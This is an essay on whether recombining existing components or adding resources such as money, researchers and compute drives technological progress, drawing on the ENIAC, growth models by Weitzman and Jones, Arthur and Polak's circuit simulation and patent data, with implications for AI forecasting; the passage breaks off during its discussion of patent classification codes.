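# Recombination of existing components and scale of resources as sources of technological progress, and what they imply for forecasts of AI

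## What is being compared: existing parts and added resources

Historians and economists have explained technological progress in two main ways. Some start from recombination, which means joining existing components to make a new technology. A component is any device, method or idea that can be part of something else. Others start from scale, the amount of resources people put in, whether capital, researchers, production volume or computing power. The two accounts are compatible, and most technologies illustrate both, but they differ on what has held progress back. This difference now matters in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), where spending on computers has grown very fast and forecasters disagree about how much of the improvement came from that spending.

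The ENIAC, an electronic computer that the United States Army commissioned in 1943 to calculate artillery firing tables, is a convenient example because its parts and costs are both on record. *Faster, Faster*, the chapter on the machine in the book *Reckoners*, traces the parts of the first computers to older industries: vacuum tubes came from radios, relays from telephones, and punched cards from accounting machines. The ENIAC's storage circuit was a modified version of the 1919 Eccles-Jordan flip-flop, a pair of tubes in which only one conducts at a time. Physicists had already used descendants of that circuit to count cosmic rays. For input, the builders used an IBM card reader.

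*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) lists the resources that went into building ENIAC. The first contract committed $61,700 for six months of research and development, and nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22. The finished machine had 19,000 tubes, weighed over thirty tons and drew almost 200 kilowatts. Building it took about 200,000 hours of labour.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether the ENIAC came from old parts or from Army money could be asking where the design came from, what limits how quickly such designs arrive, or how much of a measured gain in performance comes from better methods and how much from more resources.

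The ENIAC came largely from existing parts, as nearly every technology does. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, concluded from a long study of particular technologies that the components of any new one already existed, or that people could construct them from things that did. He added a second source of parts, the capture of newly discovered physical phenomena, because recombining flint tools alone could not have produced a magnetic resonance scanner. If he is right about all technologies, having old parts cannot explain why some arrived earlier than others.

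It is harder to tell whether existing parts or added resources set the pace of progress. By 1943, engineers at IBM and RCA in the United States and Helmut Schreyer in Germany had worked out electronic circuits for calculation. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, had nearly finished an electronic machine for solving linear equations. That several people had the parts suggests that money and urgent demand were scarce. *Faster, Faster* partly supports this, arguing that nobody would have built the ENIAC without the wartime need for firing tables, though somebody would eventually have built an electronic computer. But work on Atanasoff's machine stalled on one unit, a device for reading and writing cards much faster than commercial equipment could. The problem could equally have been a missing component or a shortage of engineering effort, and we can't tell which from the history.

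The laser printer has the same ambiguity. It combined a computer, a laser and xerography (the dry copying process). According to the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers*, Gary Starkweather of Xerox made the prototype by modifying a standard office copier, and a commercial version took almost five more years. The National Academies' memorial *Gary K. Starkweather* describes how he moved to Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, looking for supportive managers and for colleagues who could build the digital hardware and software. It also mentions a newly available modulator for the laser beam. The project therefore gained both extra staff and a new part.

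Not knowing what to try may also limit the pace of progress. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, point out that 50 elements allow over a quadrillion combinations, and that checking them all at one a minute would take more than two billion years. Possible combinations are therefore never scarce. Felin and Singell argue that people search through them using theories about which ones should work. Paying for more trials could also cover more of the possibilities, and much of the disagreement about AI is over how far money can substitute for insight in this way.

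Weik reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, while the differential analyser (a mechanical analogue machine) needed 15 minutes and the ENIAC 30 seconds. The ENIAC was therefore about 2,400 times faster than the person and 30 times faster than the analyser. Part of the gain came from electronic switching and part from the number of tubes working at once. Measuring each share would require figures for a small electronic machine and for a non-electronic machine with the ENIAC's budget, and Weik gives neither.

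Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An industry could build only from existing parts and still progress at a rate that depends on its budget. Even if a large share of progress is attributed to resources, they may not have been the bottleneck, because the spending may have become worthwhile only once a new method existed.

### Where the two accounts come from

Economists usually trace recombination to Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, published in German in 1911 and in English in 1934, he described production as combining materials and forces, and defined development as carrying out "new combinations" that do not grow out of old ones by small steps. He remarked that adding mail coaches one after another would never produce a railway. His new combinations cover new goods, new methods of production, new markets, new sources of supply and new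 ways of organising an industry. Later writers, including Martin Weitzman in his model of growth from combined ideas, mostly use "recombination" more narrowly, to mean joining components or pieces of knowledge.

Schumpeter also ranked the two causes, writing that new uses of existing resources, rather than saving or a larger supply of labour, had changed the economic world over the previous fifty years. This is more a historian's judgement than a measurement, and he qualified it. Anyone carrying out a new combination needs command over means of production, usually through credit. In his view, growth in population and wealth is also often a condition of development, though it does not create development by itself. His ranking is therefore compatible with resources determining how fast development happens.

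American writers of the 1920s and 1930s approached invention through sociology and history. *The structure of invention* (2007) groups William Ogburn and Seabury Colum Gilfillan with Usher and Kaempffert. Ogburn treated inventions as mainly recombinations of existing elements of culture. In the telegraph, for example, the coils, batteries and circuit were all familiar. According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary of his work, he considered mental ability nearly constant and focused instead on the accumulated stock of earlier inventions, which tends to grow exponentially. His main evidence for this view was a published list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list is good evidence that inventors depend on a common stock, but weaker evidence that the stock alone determines when an invention appears, since people working at the same time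 often also share the same demand and sources of money. Ogburn himself acknowledged that a larger population might supply more ability.

Gilfillan, who wrote a history of the ship, went further and denied that important inventions have inventors or dates. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) quotes his view that they grow "by petty accretions". Gilfillan argued that Robert Fulton did not invent the steamboat but made money from one, and that his profits drew in other inventors. Progress was slow before Fulton and rapid afterwards. In this account, the steamboat's design came from accumulated parts, but progress sped up because profit attracted more effort. Schumpeter, who stressed sudden change, saw no conflict with Gilfillan's gradualism. He wrote to Gilfillan in 1935 that the conditions for an innovation can build up continuously and discharge all at once, as electric energy does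 in lightning.

The view that research is an input one can buy took shape somewhat later, although the economist Ralph Epstein had already listed the prospect of profit among the theories of invention in 1926. According to Ballandonne, the economics of invention became an established field in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and its classics are papers by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow. Nelson and Arrow both asked whether private firms would spend enough on research, which assumes that spending produces something. That assumption leads easily to a production function, a formula that takes money and researchers as inputs and gives new knowledge as output. The output is hard to measure because inventions, unlike salaries, have no natural unit. Economists were already debating how to measure inventions at a conference in Minnesota in 1960, where Gilfillan was one of the commentators.

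### Terms used for AI

Resources are easier to measure in AI than in most fields because computing power can be counted. Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using data. Training compute is the compute used to train a given model, and experiment compute is the compute used to try out research ideas, whether or not any finished model uses them.

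A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that describes how a model's error falls as compute, parameters or data grow. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the error, C is the compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants estimated from the runs.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 4 × 10^21 FLOP to reach some level and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^21. This expresses improvements in methods and hardware in the same unit, which is convenient as long as the gain is the same at every scale. Researchers often estimate what a method contributes by running an ablation,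 in which they remove one part of a system, or restore its older version, and measure the difference.

### Why shares depend on the order of counting

Suppose researchers test an old method and a new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute, and score the results so that higher is better.

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 4 |
| New method | 2 | 16 |

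Going from the old method with little compute to the new method with much compute raises the score 16-fold, from 1 to 16. If the method changes first, the score rises from 1 to 2 and the added compute then raises it to 16, so the method contributes a 2-fold gain and the compute an 8-fold gain. If the compute changes first, the score rises from 1 to 4 and the new method then raises it to 16, so each contributes a 4-fold gain. A 16-fold gain is four doublings. The method accounts for one of them in the first case, a quarter of the progress, and two in the second, or half. Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores.

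The order matters because the method and compute interact. If the method doubled the score at any level of compute, the last cell would hold 8 and the order would not matter. It holds 16, and the extra factor of 2 appears only when the new method and the larger compute are both present. Averaging the two orders gives the method one and a half doublings, but that is a convention for dividing a joint effect. An ablation of the finished system gives the higher figure here, 4-fold, because it removes the method at the larger compute, where the method has more effect.

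The same example shows how estimates of effective compute can go wrong. Suppose "little" compute is 1 unit and "much" is 16, and scores follow a power law between the two points and beyond them. The old method's score is then the square root of its compute. The new method scores 2 with 1 unit of compute, and the old method needs 4 units to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. The new method scores 16 with 16 units, and the old method needs 256 to match it, so the gain is 16. A forecaster who applied the small run's gain to the large run would calculate 64 units of effective compute and predict a score of 8, half the true figure. Methods whose gain changes with compute are called scale-dependent innovations, and only experiments can show how common they are.

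### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models of recombination and research can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether possible combinations multiply faster than anyone can test them, but not whether those assumptions hold. Large samples of inventions, patents and papers mainly provide evidence about where new work comes from. Researchers can use them to count how often new work combines old elements and to test whether unusual combinations do better, although a patent's classification is only a rough guide to its parts.

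Case histories give dates, which can show whether the last component or the money arrived later. They are useful for studying the pace of progress in a single case but a poor basis for generalising, partly because historians mostly write about successes. Measurements of research effort, production and compute cover whole industries, but inputs and outputs both tend to rise year after year, so a close fit between them does not show which drove the other.

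Training experiments provide the best evidence on shares because they can fill all four cells of a table like the one above. But they cover only the methods that someone chose to retest, at sizes that someone could afford to run repeatedly. Statistical comparisons of released AI models include the largest systems, but analysts have to infer the missing cells from models that differ in many ways at once. A forecaster who starts from measured shares also has to assume how quickly new methods and more compute will arrive.

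## Models of invention as combination

A stock of N components contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each component can join any of the N − 1 others and the order makes no difference. It contains 2^N subsets, because each component is either included or left out. Ten components give 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, while a hundred give 4,950 pairs and about 1.27 × 10^30 subsets. The subsets include the empty one and the N single components, which combine nothing, but these become a negligible share of the total as N grows. Adding one more component creates N new pairs and doubles the number of subsets.

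Successful combinations can also be combined in turn. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through a case that starts with 100 ideas and in which 1% of all pairs prove useful. Testing the 4,950 pairs yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks like an ordinary exponential for several rounds but then becomes explosive, with 1.6 million untried pairs after five rounds and 153 million after six.

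Growth in income per person has been fairly steady for about a century. If invention works by combining existing components, something must be keeping the rapidly growing number of possible combinations from producing explosive growth. Economists have proposed several explanations, which differ mainly in the resources needed to find out whether a combination is useful.

### Weitzman: every pair needs money

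Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to the work of an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his equations. Let A(t) be the number of useful ideas at time t. The number of pairs that become possible in a period is

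H(t) = C₂(A(t)) − C₂(A(t − 1)), where C₂(A) = A(A − 1)/2.

Society spends a fraction s of its output Y on research and spreads the money over these pairs, so each receives sY/H. A pair becomes a useful idea with probability π(sY/H). This probability is zero without spending, rises with spending at a rate that never increases, and cannot exceed 1. Then

new useful ideas = H × π(sY/H).

To illustrate the effect, suppose the research budget is 1,000 units and π(x) = x/(1 + x), a simple function with the right shape.

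| New pairs | Spending per pair | Chance that a pair succeeds | Expected new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 999.9 |

Increasing the number of possible pairs from 10 to 1,000 raises the number of new ideas about fiftyfold, but increasing it from 100,000 to 10 million adds only 1%. When spending per pair, sY/H, is very small, π(x) is close to π′(0)x, where π′(0) is the slope of π at zero. The number of new ideas is then close to H × π′(0) × sY/H = π′(0)sY, which doesn't depend on H, and the expected cost of a useful idea approaches 1/π′(0). Doubling the budget then doubles the number of new ideas, while doubling the number of possible pairs barely changes it.

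This point always arrives in a growing economy of Weitzman's kind, because pairs multiply faster than output. The long-run growth rate is

g = F(s_K, sLπ′(0)),

where F is the function that converts capital and labour into output, s_K is the share of output that society invests in capital, and L is the amount of labour. The formula for counting combinations has dropped out entirely. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* puts the same point in dollars. If testing a pair cost $1 million, the entire American GDP of 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That covers the 1.6 million pairs waiting after five rounds, but not the 153 million waiting after six.

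In this model, a society's progress is limited by its existing components when it has few ideas and by its resources when it has many. These limits are hard to separate even in this model, because research is funded from output, which depends on earlier inventions.

Weitzman fixed the share of output that goes to research. Tsur and Zemel let the economy choose it, and found that a constant share is the best policy only in the long run. Before that, the best policy can be to spend nothing on research or to spend everything on it. They also found that an economy capable of sustained growth still stagnates if its starting capital is below a threshold, because research does not stay worth its cost for long enough. Two economies with the same ideas can therefore have quite different futures if one starts with more capital. This is probably the clearest case in these models of resources determining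 whether progress happens.

These results depend on how π behaves near zero. If some pairs succeeded without any spending, or if tiny sums were disproportionately effective, the number of new ideas would keep rising with H and growth would accelerate without limit. For instance, if π(x) were close to √x for small x, the flow of new ideas would be √(H × sY), so extra combinations would always help. But if complicated ideas are harder to combine than simple ones, the cost of a useful idea rises over time, which is one possible explanation for the fall in research productivity that economists have measured in semiconductors. Weitzman considered both possibilities. According to the essay, growth can become infinite in the first case and stop altogether in the second, and his model gives no way of telling in advance which case applies.

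### Jones: the best of very many recipes

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, so the light bulb is one more source of light alongside the candle, rather than a better one. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, accounts for this difference by giving each combination, or recipe, a level of productivity and assuming that people use only the best recipe they have found. He treats each productivity as an independent random draw from one fixed distribution. Most draws are poor, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most possible combinations are like chicken ice cream.

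The best result improves slowly as the number of draws, K, rises. If someone has made K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is roughly 1/K, because any draw is as likely as any other to be the best. Suppose the distribution has an exponential tail, meaning that the probability of a draw above x is e^(−θx), where a larger θ makes high values rarer. Calling the record Z, we have

e^(−θZ) ≈ 1/K, and so Z ≈ (ln K)/θ.

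With θ = 1, a thousand draws give a best result of about 6.9 and a million draws give about 13.8, so squaring the number of draws only doubles the record. If the number of draws grew by a fixed percentage each year, the record would rise by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

Suppose the draws are all the recipes that N ingredients allow, so that K = 2^N. Then ln K = N ln 2, and the best result is about 0.69N/θ. With θ = 1, that is 6.9 for ten ingredients and 69 for a hundred. Because the best result is proportional to the number of ingredients, productivity grows by 2% a year if N does. Recipes become exponentially rarer as their productivity rises, but the number of recipes grows exponentially with N, and for this distribution the two effects cancel.

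For other distributions they may not. Jones proves that the argument about records holds for any continuous distribution, and works out how the best result rises in each case. Leaving out constants:

| Upper tail of the distribution | Best of K draws | Best of 2^N draws | Result if N grows at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick) | K^(1/β) | 2^(N/β) | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | e^√N | Growth rate keeps rising |
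| Exponential | ln K | N | Steady growth, at the same rate as N |
| Normal | √(ln K) | √N | Steady growth, at half the rate of N |
| Gompertz (very thin) | ln(ln K) | ln N | Fixed yearly gains, so the growth rate fades |

Here β measures how thin the Pareto tail is. Steady growth needs a tail somewhere in the middle of the table, where many familiar distributions fall. This makes the result less fragile than it might look, but nobody can observe the distribution of all possible technologies.

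Jones does offer an indirect test. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum produces steady growth when ideas are drawn from a distribution with a Pareto tail and the number of draws rises only exponentially. New ideas in that model are large, each improving on the last by a proportion, so a constant flow of them is enough. With a thin tail, new ideas are small and the flow has to grow. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. By 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 a year, about half of them to foreigners. Jones acknowledges that patent law changed in between, so he also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents based on their text, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though unevenly. He thinks the evidence favours thin tails. That seems fair, but a rising flow of patents is evidence about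 the size of the typical improvement, not about whether anyone has evaluated anything like 2^N recipes.

### What Jones assumes about evaluation

The stock of ingredients in Jones's model grows according to

dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ,

where R is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier and negative if they make them harder. In the long run N grows at the rate λg_L/(1 − φ), where g_L is the growth rate of the population and hence of the research workforce. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, a workforce growing by 1% a year means that N also grows by 1% a year. So the combinations prevent growth from fading, but people determine how fast it is. Jones gives combinations a much larger part than Weitzman did, and growth in his model still depends on adding researchers.

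The model makes the questionable assumption that a researcher who adds one ingredient gains the productivity of every recipe that contains it. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 recipes and the 101st adds 1.27 × 10^30, yet the model assumes that evaluating the larger set takes no more effort. The effort per recipe therefore falls exponentially towards zero as ingredients are added.

If each recipe instead took a fixed amount of work, K could grow only as fast as research effort. With both growing by 4% a year and θ = 1, the record would rise by 0.04 a year, which is 0.4% growth when the record is 10 and 0.2% when it is 20. Weitzman's model grows steadily when evaluating ideas takes resources, because he assumes that a constant proportion of well-funded ideas will work. Jones's model would stagnate under the same requirement, because its good ideas keep getting rarer.

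Jones replies that chess grandmasters often find the best move after examining only a few continuations, even though the number of possible ones grows combinatorially. Inventors may also be able to reject bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance and spend their time on serious candidates. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that "sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor." In the simplest version of the model, the number of recipes that beat the record each year is proportional to the number of researchers, so the serious work per person stays constant. Jones adds that research teams have been getting larger, which might mean that evaluation is getting harder, and he can account for this with a negative φ.

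Poincaré, though, was describing an experience and did not explain how the sorting happens. It is hard to believe that any mind checks every combination. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out, 266 ideas already have about 10^80 subsets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Jones also assumes that the productivities of different recipes are independent, even when the recipes share nearly all their ingredients. He mentions correlated draws as a useful extension but leaves it to others. If the draws were independent, experience with one recipe would be no guide to a similar one, and a chemist who had tested a thousand compounds would know nothing about the next. Sorting combinations without testing each one seems to require the correlations between similar recipes that Jones's model leaves out.

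### Ranking combinations before testing them

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, three economists, have built several models around this sorting step. The earliest, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, set out, gives each researcher access to A^φ of the world's A ideas. Here φ is between 0 and 1 and measures access, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows. Those ideas allow Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and the researcher's discoveries per period are

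β(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

where β is a general measure of research productivity and θ, which has nothing to do with the θ in Jones's tail, measures how well discovery keeps up with the number of combinations. As θ approaches zero, the expression approaches β ln Z, which is proportional to the number of accessible ideas. Agrawal and colleagues interpret that case as local search, in which the researcher starts from something that works and varies one component at a time.

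Even a small θ makes a large difference once many ideas are accessible. If β is 1, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 increases discoveries from 6.9 to 10 when 10 ideas are accessible, and from 69 to 10,230 when 100 are.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, raises θ by predicting which combinations are promising. They assume that θ falls back to zero as knowledge grows, because there will eventually be too many combinations for any method to search effectively. On that assumption, better prediction speeds up discovery for a time but does not change the long-run growth rate. If θ instead settled at any positive value, growth would eventually accelerate without bound. They acknowledge that their assumption is convenient, because the model breaks down if growth is unbounded. The model therefore cannot show whether prediction tools will cause a temporary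 boost or explosive growth, because the assumption about θ determines the result.

In the same model, tools that help researchers find existing knowledge, such as search engines, have a more lasting effect because they raise φ. Long-run growth is λn/(1 − φ), where n is population growth and λ again allows for duplication. With λ = 1 and n = 1%, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift growth from 2% to 2.5% a year.

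A later model, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023), has a fixed set of 2^N possible designs. Each test costs c, and a success is worth 1. The problem is like that of a drug company choosing which molecules to test. A predictive model, which might be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, assigns each design a probability of success q. The best strategy is to test designs in descending order of q, stopping at the first success or when q falls below c.

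Suppose there are 1,000 designs, of which about ten would work, and a test costs 2% of the value of a working design. Without any information, each design has a 1% chance of working, so a test costs more than its expected return and the company tests nothing. A better predictive model might give 20 designs a 20% chance each and the other 980 about 0.6%. If the results are independent, testing the 20 one at a time until one works succeeds 99% of the time and takes about five tests on average. The search is now worthwhile, even though the number of working designs and the price of a test haven't changed.

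Better prediction can also reduce testing. If each test cost 0.005, the company would go ahead even without information and need about 100 tests on average. The predictive model would cut this to about seven. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) similarly find that AI can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation.

Even with a good ranking, candidates still have to be tested. Agrawal and colleagues argue that much of the gain from prediction may never appear without heavy investment in testing capacity. Laboratories can get results sooner by testing many candidates at once, but they then pay for tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. If each test is fast, they can avoid this waste by testing in sequence, which is part of the case for automated laboratories. Weitzman's limit still applies, although the money now goes only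 to the top-ranked candidates.

The gains should also differ between fields, because prediction depends on data about similar cases. The model works only if related designs have related chances of success, a correlation that Jones set aside. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast data-rich biology with physics, where anomalies that might prompt new ideas are sparse. They treat AI as a tool that improves researchers' search through combinations rather than as a replacement for researchers.

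### A simulation with logic circuits

The economists' equations treat combinations as interchangeable, so they don't show how a complicated device is built from simpler ones, or what happens if one of the simpler ones is missing. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), Arthur and Polak studied both questions using logic circuits, whose behaviour a computer can check exactly. They usually started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

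Arthur and Polak also wrote a list of needs, each with a truth table giving the correct output for every possible input. The list included simple needs, such as NOT, AND and OR, and harder ones, such as comparing or adding two numbers of up to eight bits. Each step of the simulation then ran as follows.

1. The program picked between 2 and 12 components at random from the NAND gate, the constants 0 and 1, and the circuits it had already kept.
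2. It wired them together at random, without loops, and tried different internal wires as outputs.
3. It compared the truth table of each resulting circuit with the list of needs.
4. It kept a circuit that came closer to some need than any existing circuit, or that did the same job with fewer or cheaper parts. The new circuit replaced the inferior one wherever that was in use, and became available as a single component for later steps.

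A step ended when the program found a useful circuit or had tried the maximum number of combinations, so one step could include many trials.

Arthur reports in *An Experiment in Evolution* that 250,000 steps took about 20 hours of machine time. The most complex circuits to appear in that many steps were 8-way versions of AND, OR and exclusive-or, a circuit applying exclusive-or to three pairs of bits, a 4-bit equality test, a 3-bit comparison and a 4-bit adder, though no single run produced all of them. Progress came in bursts. Soon after a circuit for OR appeared, so did versions with three, four and five inputs. In Arthur's example, a full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following quickly.

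Arthur and Polak then narrowed the list to needs that they considered useful for building adders: NOT, implication, two-input OR and exclusive-or, the full adder, and adders from one to eight bits. They also describe streamlining the process further by introducing harder needs only after the program has met easier ones. An 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps, whereas with the general list some runs needed over 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. However, the narrower list produced a smaller library of circuits for other purposes.

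Chance alone cannot explain how the program found an 8-bit adder, because a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs has more than 10^177,554 possible truth tables. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shortened list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder, a far easier target, in a million steps. That was more than 15 times as many steps as in the successful run.

### Stepping stones and the number of trials

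Simple arithmetic suggests why the extra steps helped so little. Suppose a device has four parts and a random trial gets any given part right one time in a hundred. Someone who can keep each part once it works, and then look for the next, needs about 400 trials on average. Someone who has to get all four right at once needs about 100 million, which is 250,000 times as many. The gap would be much wider with more parts, and with only one part there would be none. More trials can therefore make up for missing intermediates only when few parts have to be right at once.

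Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs, but the program could still have wired one up by chance. It would not have kept the circuit, though, because nothing on the list called for it. The experiment is therefore evidence that there must be demand for the intermediate devices, which is a slightly different claim from saying that the devices must exist. Partly correct circuits could also help. One 2-bit adder developed from a circuit that got the two higher-order output bits right and the lowest one wrong. With the full adder on the list, the 2-bit adder occasionally appeared before the full adder did.

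The result also depends on targets that are easy to build up in steps from simpler ones. Adders suit this because long adders repeat the pattern of short ones. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as the complicated needs, the usual stepping stones often did not lead to them. Random truth tables also worked less well as stepping stones. How much real technology resembles adders in this respect is an open question.

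The simulation provides little evidence about scale, because each trial takes very little computing time. A run of 250,000 steps took twenty hours, or about 0.3 seconds a step, and complicated circuits do not need a larger budget than simple ones. The psychohistory essay used $1 million a test as an illustration. At that price, counting only one test per step, the run that found the 8-bit adder would have cost $64 billion, and the run that failed to find a 2-bit adder would have cost $1 trillion. Nobody would search at random at such prices, and Arthur and Polak accept that inventors rarely search that way. They compare their procedure to combinatorial chemistry, where chemists do make and test compounds in bulk.

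A more serious omission is that the model doesn't explain where the needs come from. Arthur and Polak chose the shortened list knowing how engineers build adders, so it already included many of the intermediate steps. Inventors of something new have no such list and mostly depend on intermediate devices that other people wanted for other reasons, as the builders of the ENIAC depended on vacuum tubes from the radio industry.

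## Large samples of inventions, patents and papers

Arthur and Polak could look up every circuit their program kept and every part inside it. For real inventions, researchers have to reconstruct that information from the history of each invention or from the records of patent offices and scientific journals. Histories are more detailed, but the largest collections cover only one or two hundred inventions, while the records cover millions.

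### Inventions traced by hand

Ogburn's list of 148 duplicates first appeared in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which he wrote with Dorothy Thomas. They drew the cases from histories of science and of practical machinery, and most of the entries are scientific. The group of machines at the end, starting with the sewing machine, has only 13 entries, though the telegraph and the telephone appear earlier in the list. The time between duplicates varies widely. Adams and Leverrier both predicted the planet Neptune in 1845, but Saccheri and Lobachevsky reached the same result about parallel lines in 1733 and 1840. That 107-year gap counts against the view that a discovery arrives as soon as its components are ready.

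A list of duplicate inventions cannot show how common duplication is. Ogburn reasonably thought that a list of inventions made only once would mean little, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something widely known. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure the rate of duplication. According to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Clancy tentatively put the rate of simultaneous scientific discovery at 2–3%, and the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years at roughly 8%.

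Potter made his own estimate from about 190 famous inventions in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, all from between 1800 and 1970. For each, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He found such people for 105 inventions (55%), and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success, including the integrated circuit. Potter suspects that his rate is so much higher than Clancy's because important problems attract more inventors. He also says that many of his classifications were judgement calls.

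Duplicates can be this common even if no particular invention is inevitable. Suppose many inventions are within reach and successful inventors hit on them at random, with an average of 0.9 inventors per invention. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, implies that nobody makes 41% of the inventions, one person makes 37%, and two or more people make 23%. Among the inventions that someone makes, 38% are duplicates, which is Potter's figure. Doubling the number of inventors would raise the share of inventions that someone makes from 59% to 83%, and the share of duplicates among them to 64%. Effort therefore makes a large difference in this example, even though every component is available from the start.

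Potter found no clear change in the rate of multiple invention between 1800 and 1970, although duplicate successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. The number of inventors grew enormously over that period. Under the random model, duplication should have risen too, unless the number of inventions within reach was growing about as fast. Such growth would fit the idea of an expanding stock of components, but 190 famous cases are too few to be strong evidence for it.

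Potter offers two explanations for duplicates. Many people see similar uses for a new component, such as a steam engine, and an important problem attracts many people to work on it. These explanations roughly correspond to recombination and scale, but his counts do not distinguish between them. More than 30 people or groups tried to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, so lack of demand was not the obstacle, though each attempt may have been too small to succeed.

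*The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969; first published in 1958) uses case histories to study who makes important inventions. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, which argues against a leading role for government in research, the sample was 61 major inventions of the twentieth century. More than half, including air conditioning, automatic transmission and Bakelite, came from individuals with very limited resources, so company laboratories can have produced at most 30. The sample leaves out atomic energy, probably the most expensive invention of the period.

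The category of individual inventor was broad. According to the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), it included people employed by universities and similar institutions if they were free to choose their own work. Inventions were classified by who did much of the pioneering work, so an invention could count as individual even if a company later spent a fortune developing it. Hintz, in *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*, found that individuals received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s. If individuals produced about half of all inventions and slightly more than half of the important ones, their inventions were about as likely to be important as those of companies. The finding is good evidence against the view that major inventions require large laboratories, but it doesn't show that laboratories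 were wasteful.

The US Defense Department's Project Hindsight looked at components more directly. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 weapon systems and worked backwards to the advances that had made each one possible. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson published the results in *Science* in 1967. The teams identified 710 advances, or about 35 per system. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science, including only 0.3% as science with no practical aim. Most of the advances were modest by themselves, and Sherwin and Isenson attributed the large gains in performance to many of them working together.

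A single missing advance can easily delay a device that needs 35 recent ones, much as missing components delayed Arthur and Polak's adders. But the count depends on how far back the teams looked. They concentrated on work done since 1945, and looking further back would have turned up more components and probably more science. All 20 systems were made for one very rich customer, so Hindsight provides little evidence about what would have happened on a smaller budget.

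### Patent codes as components

Patents allow much larger counts, because examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office give each one a set of classification codes. A code consists of a class and a subclass. In 505/160, for example, 505 stands for superconductor technology and 160 for its use above 30 kelvin in measuring or testing. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) treated each of about 161,000 codes as a component and each patent's set of codes as a combination. The codes cover only what is new about an invention, not all of its parts. When the office creates a code, it also adds it to any older patents that fit, so one consistent set of codes covers all patents since 1790.

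Youn and colleagues count each different set of codes on a patent as a combination, even if the set contains only one code. For example, five patents with the codes A, A+B, A+B, C+D+E and E contain five different codes and four different combinations.

Of patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% carry at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents have only one, compared with about 12% now. New combinations appeared at a steady rate of about 0.6 per patent for almost two centuries, so roughly 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one. New codes became much rarer after about 1870. About 150,000 had appeared by the late nineteenth century.

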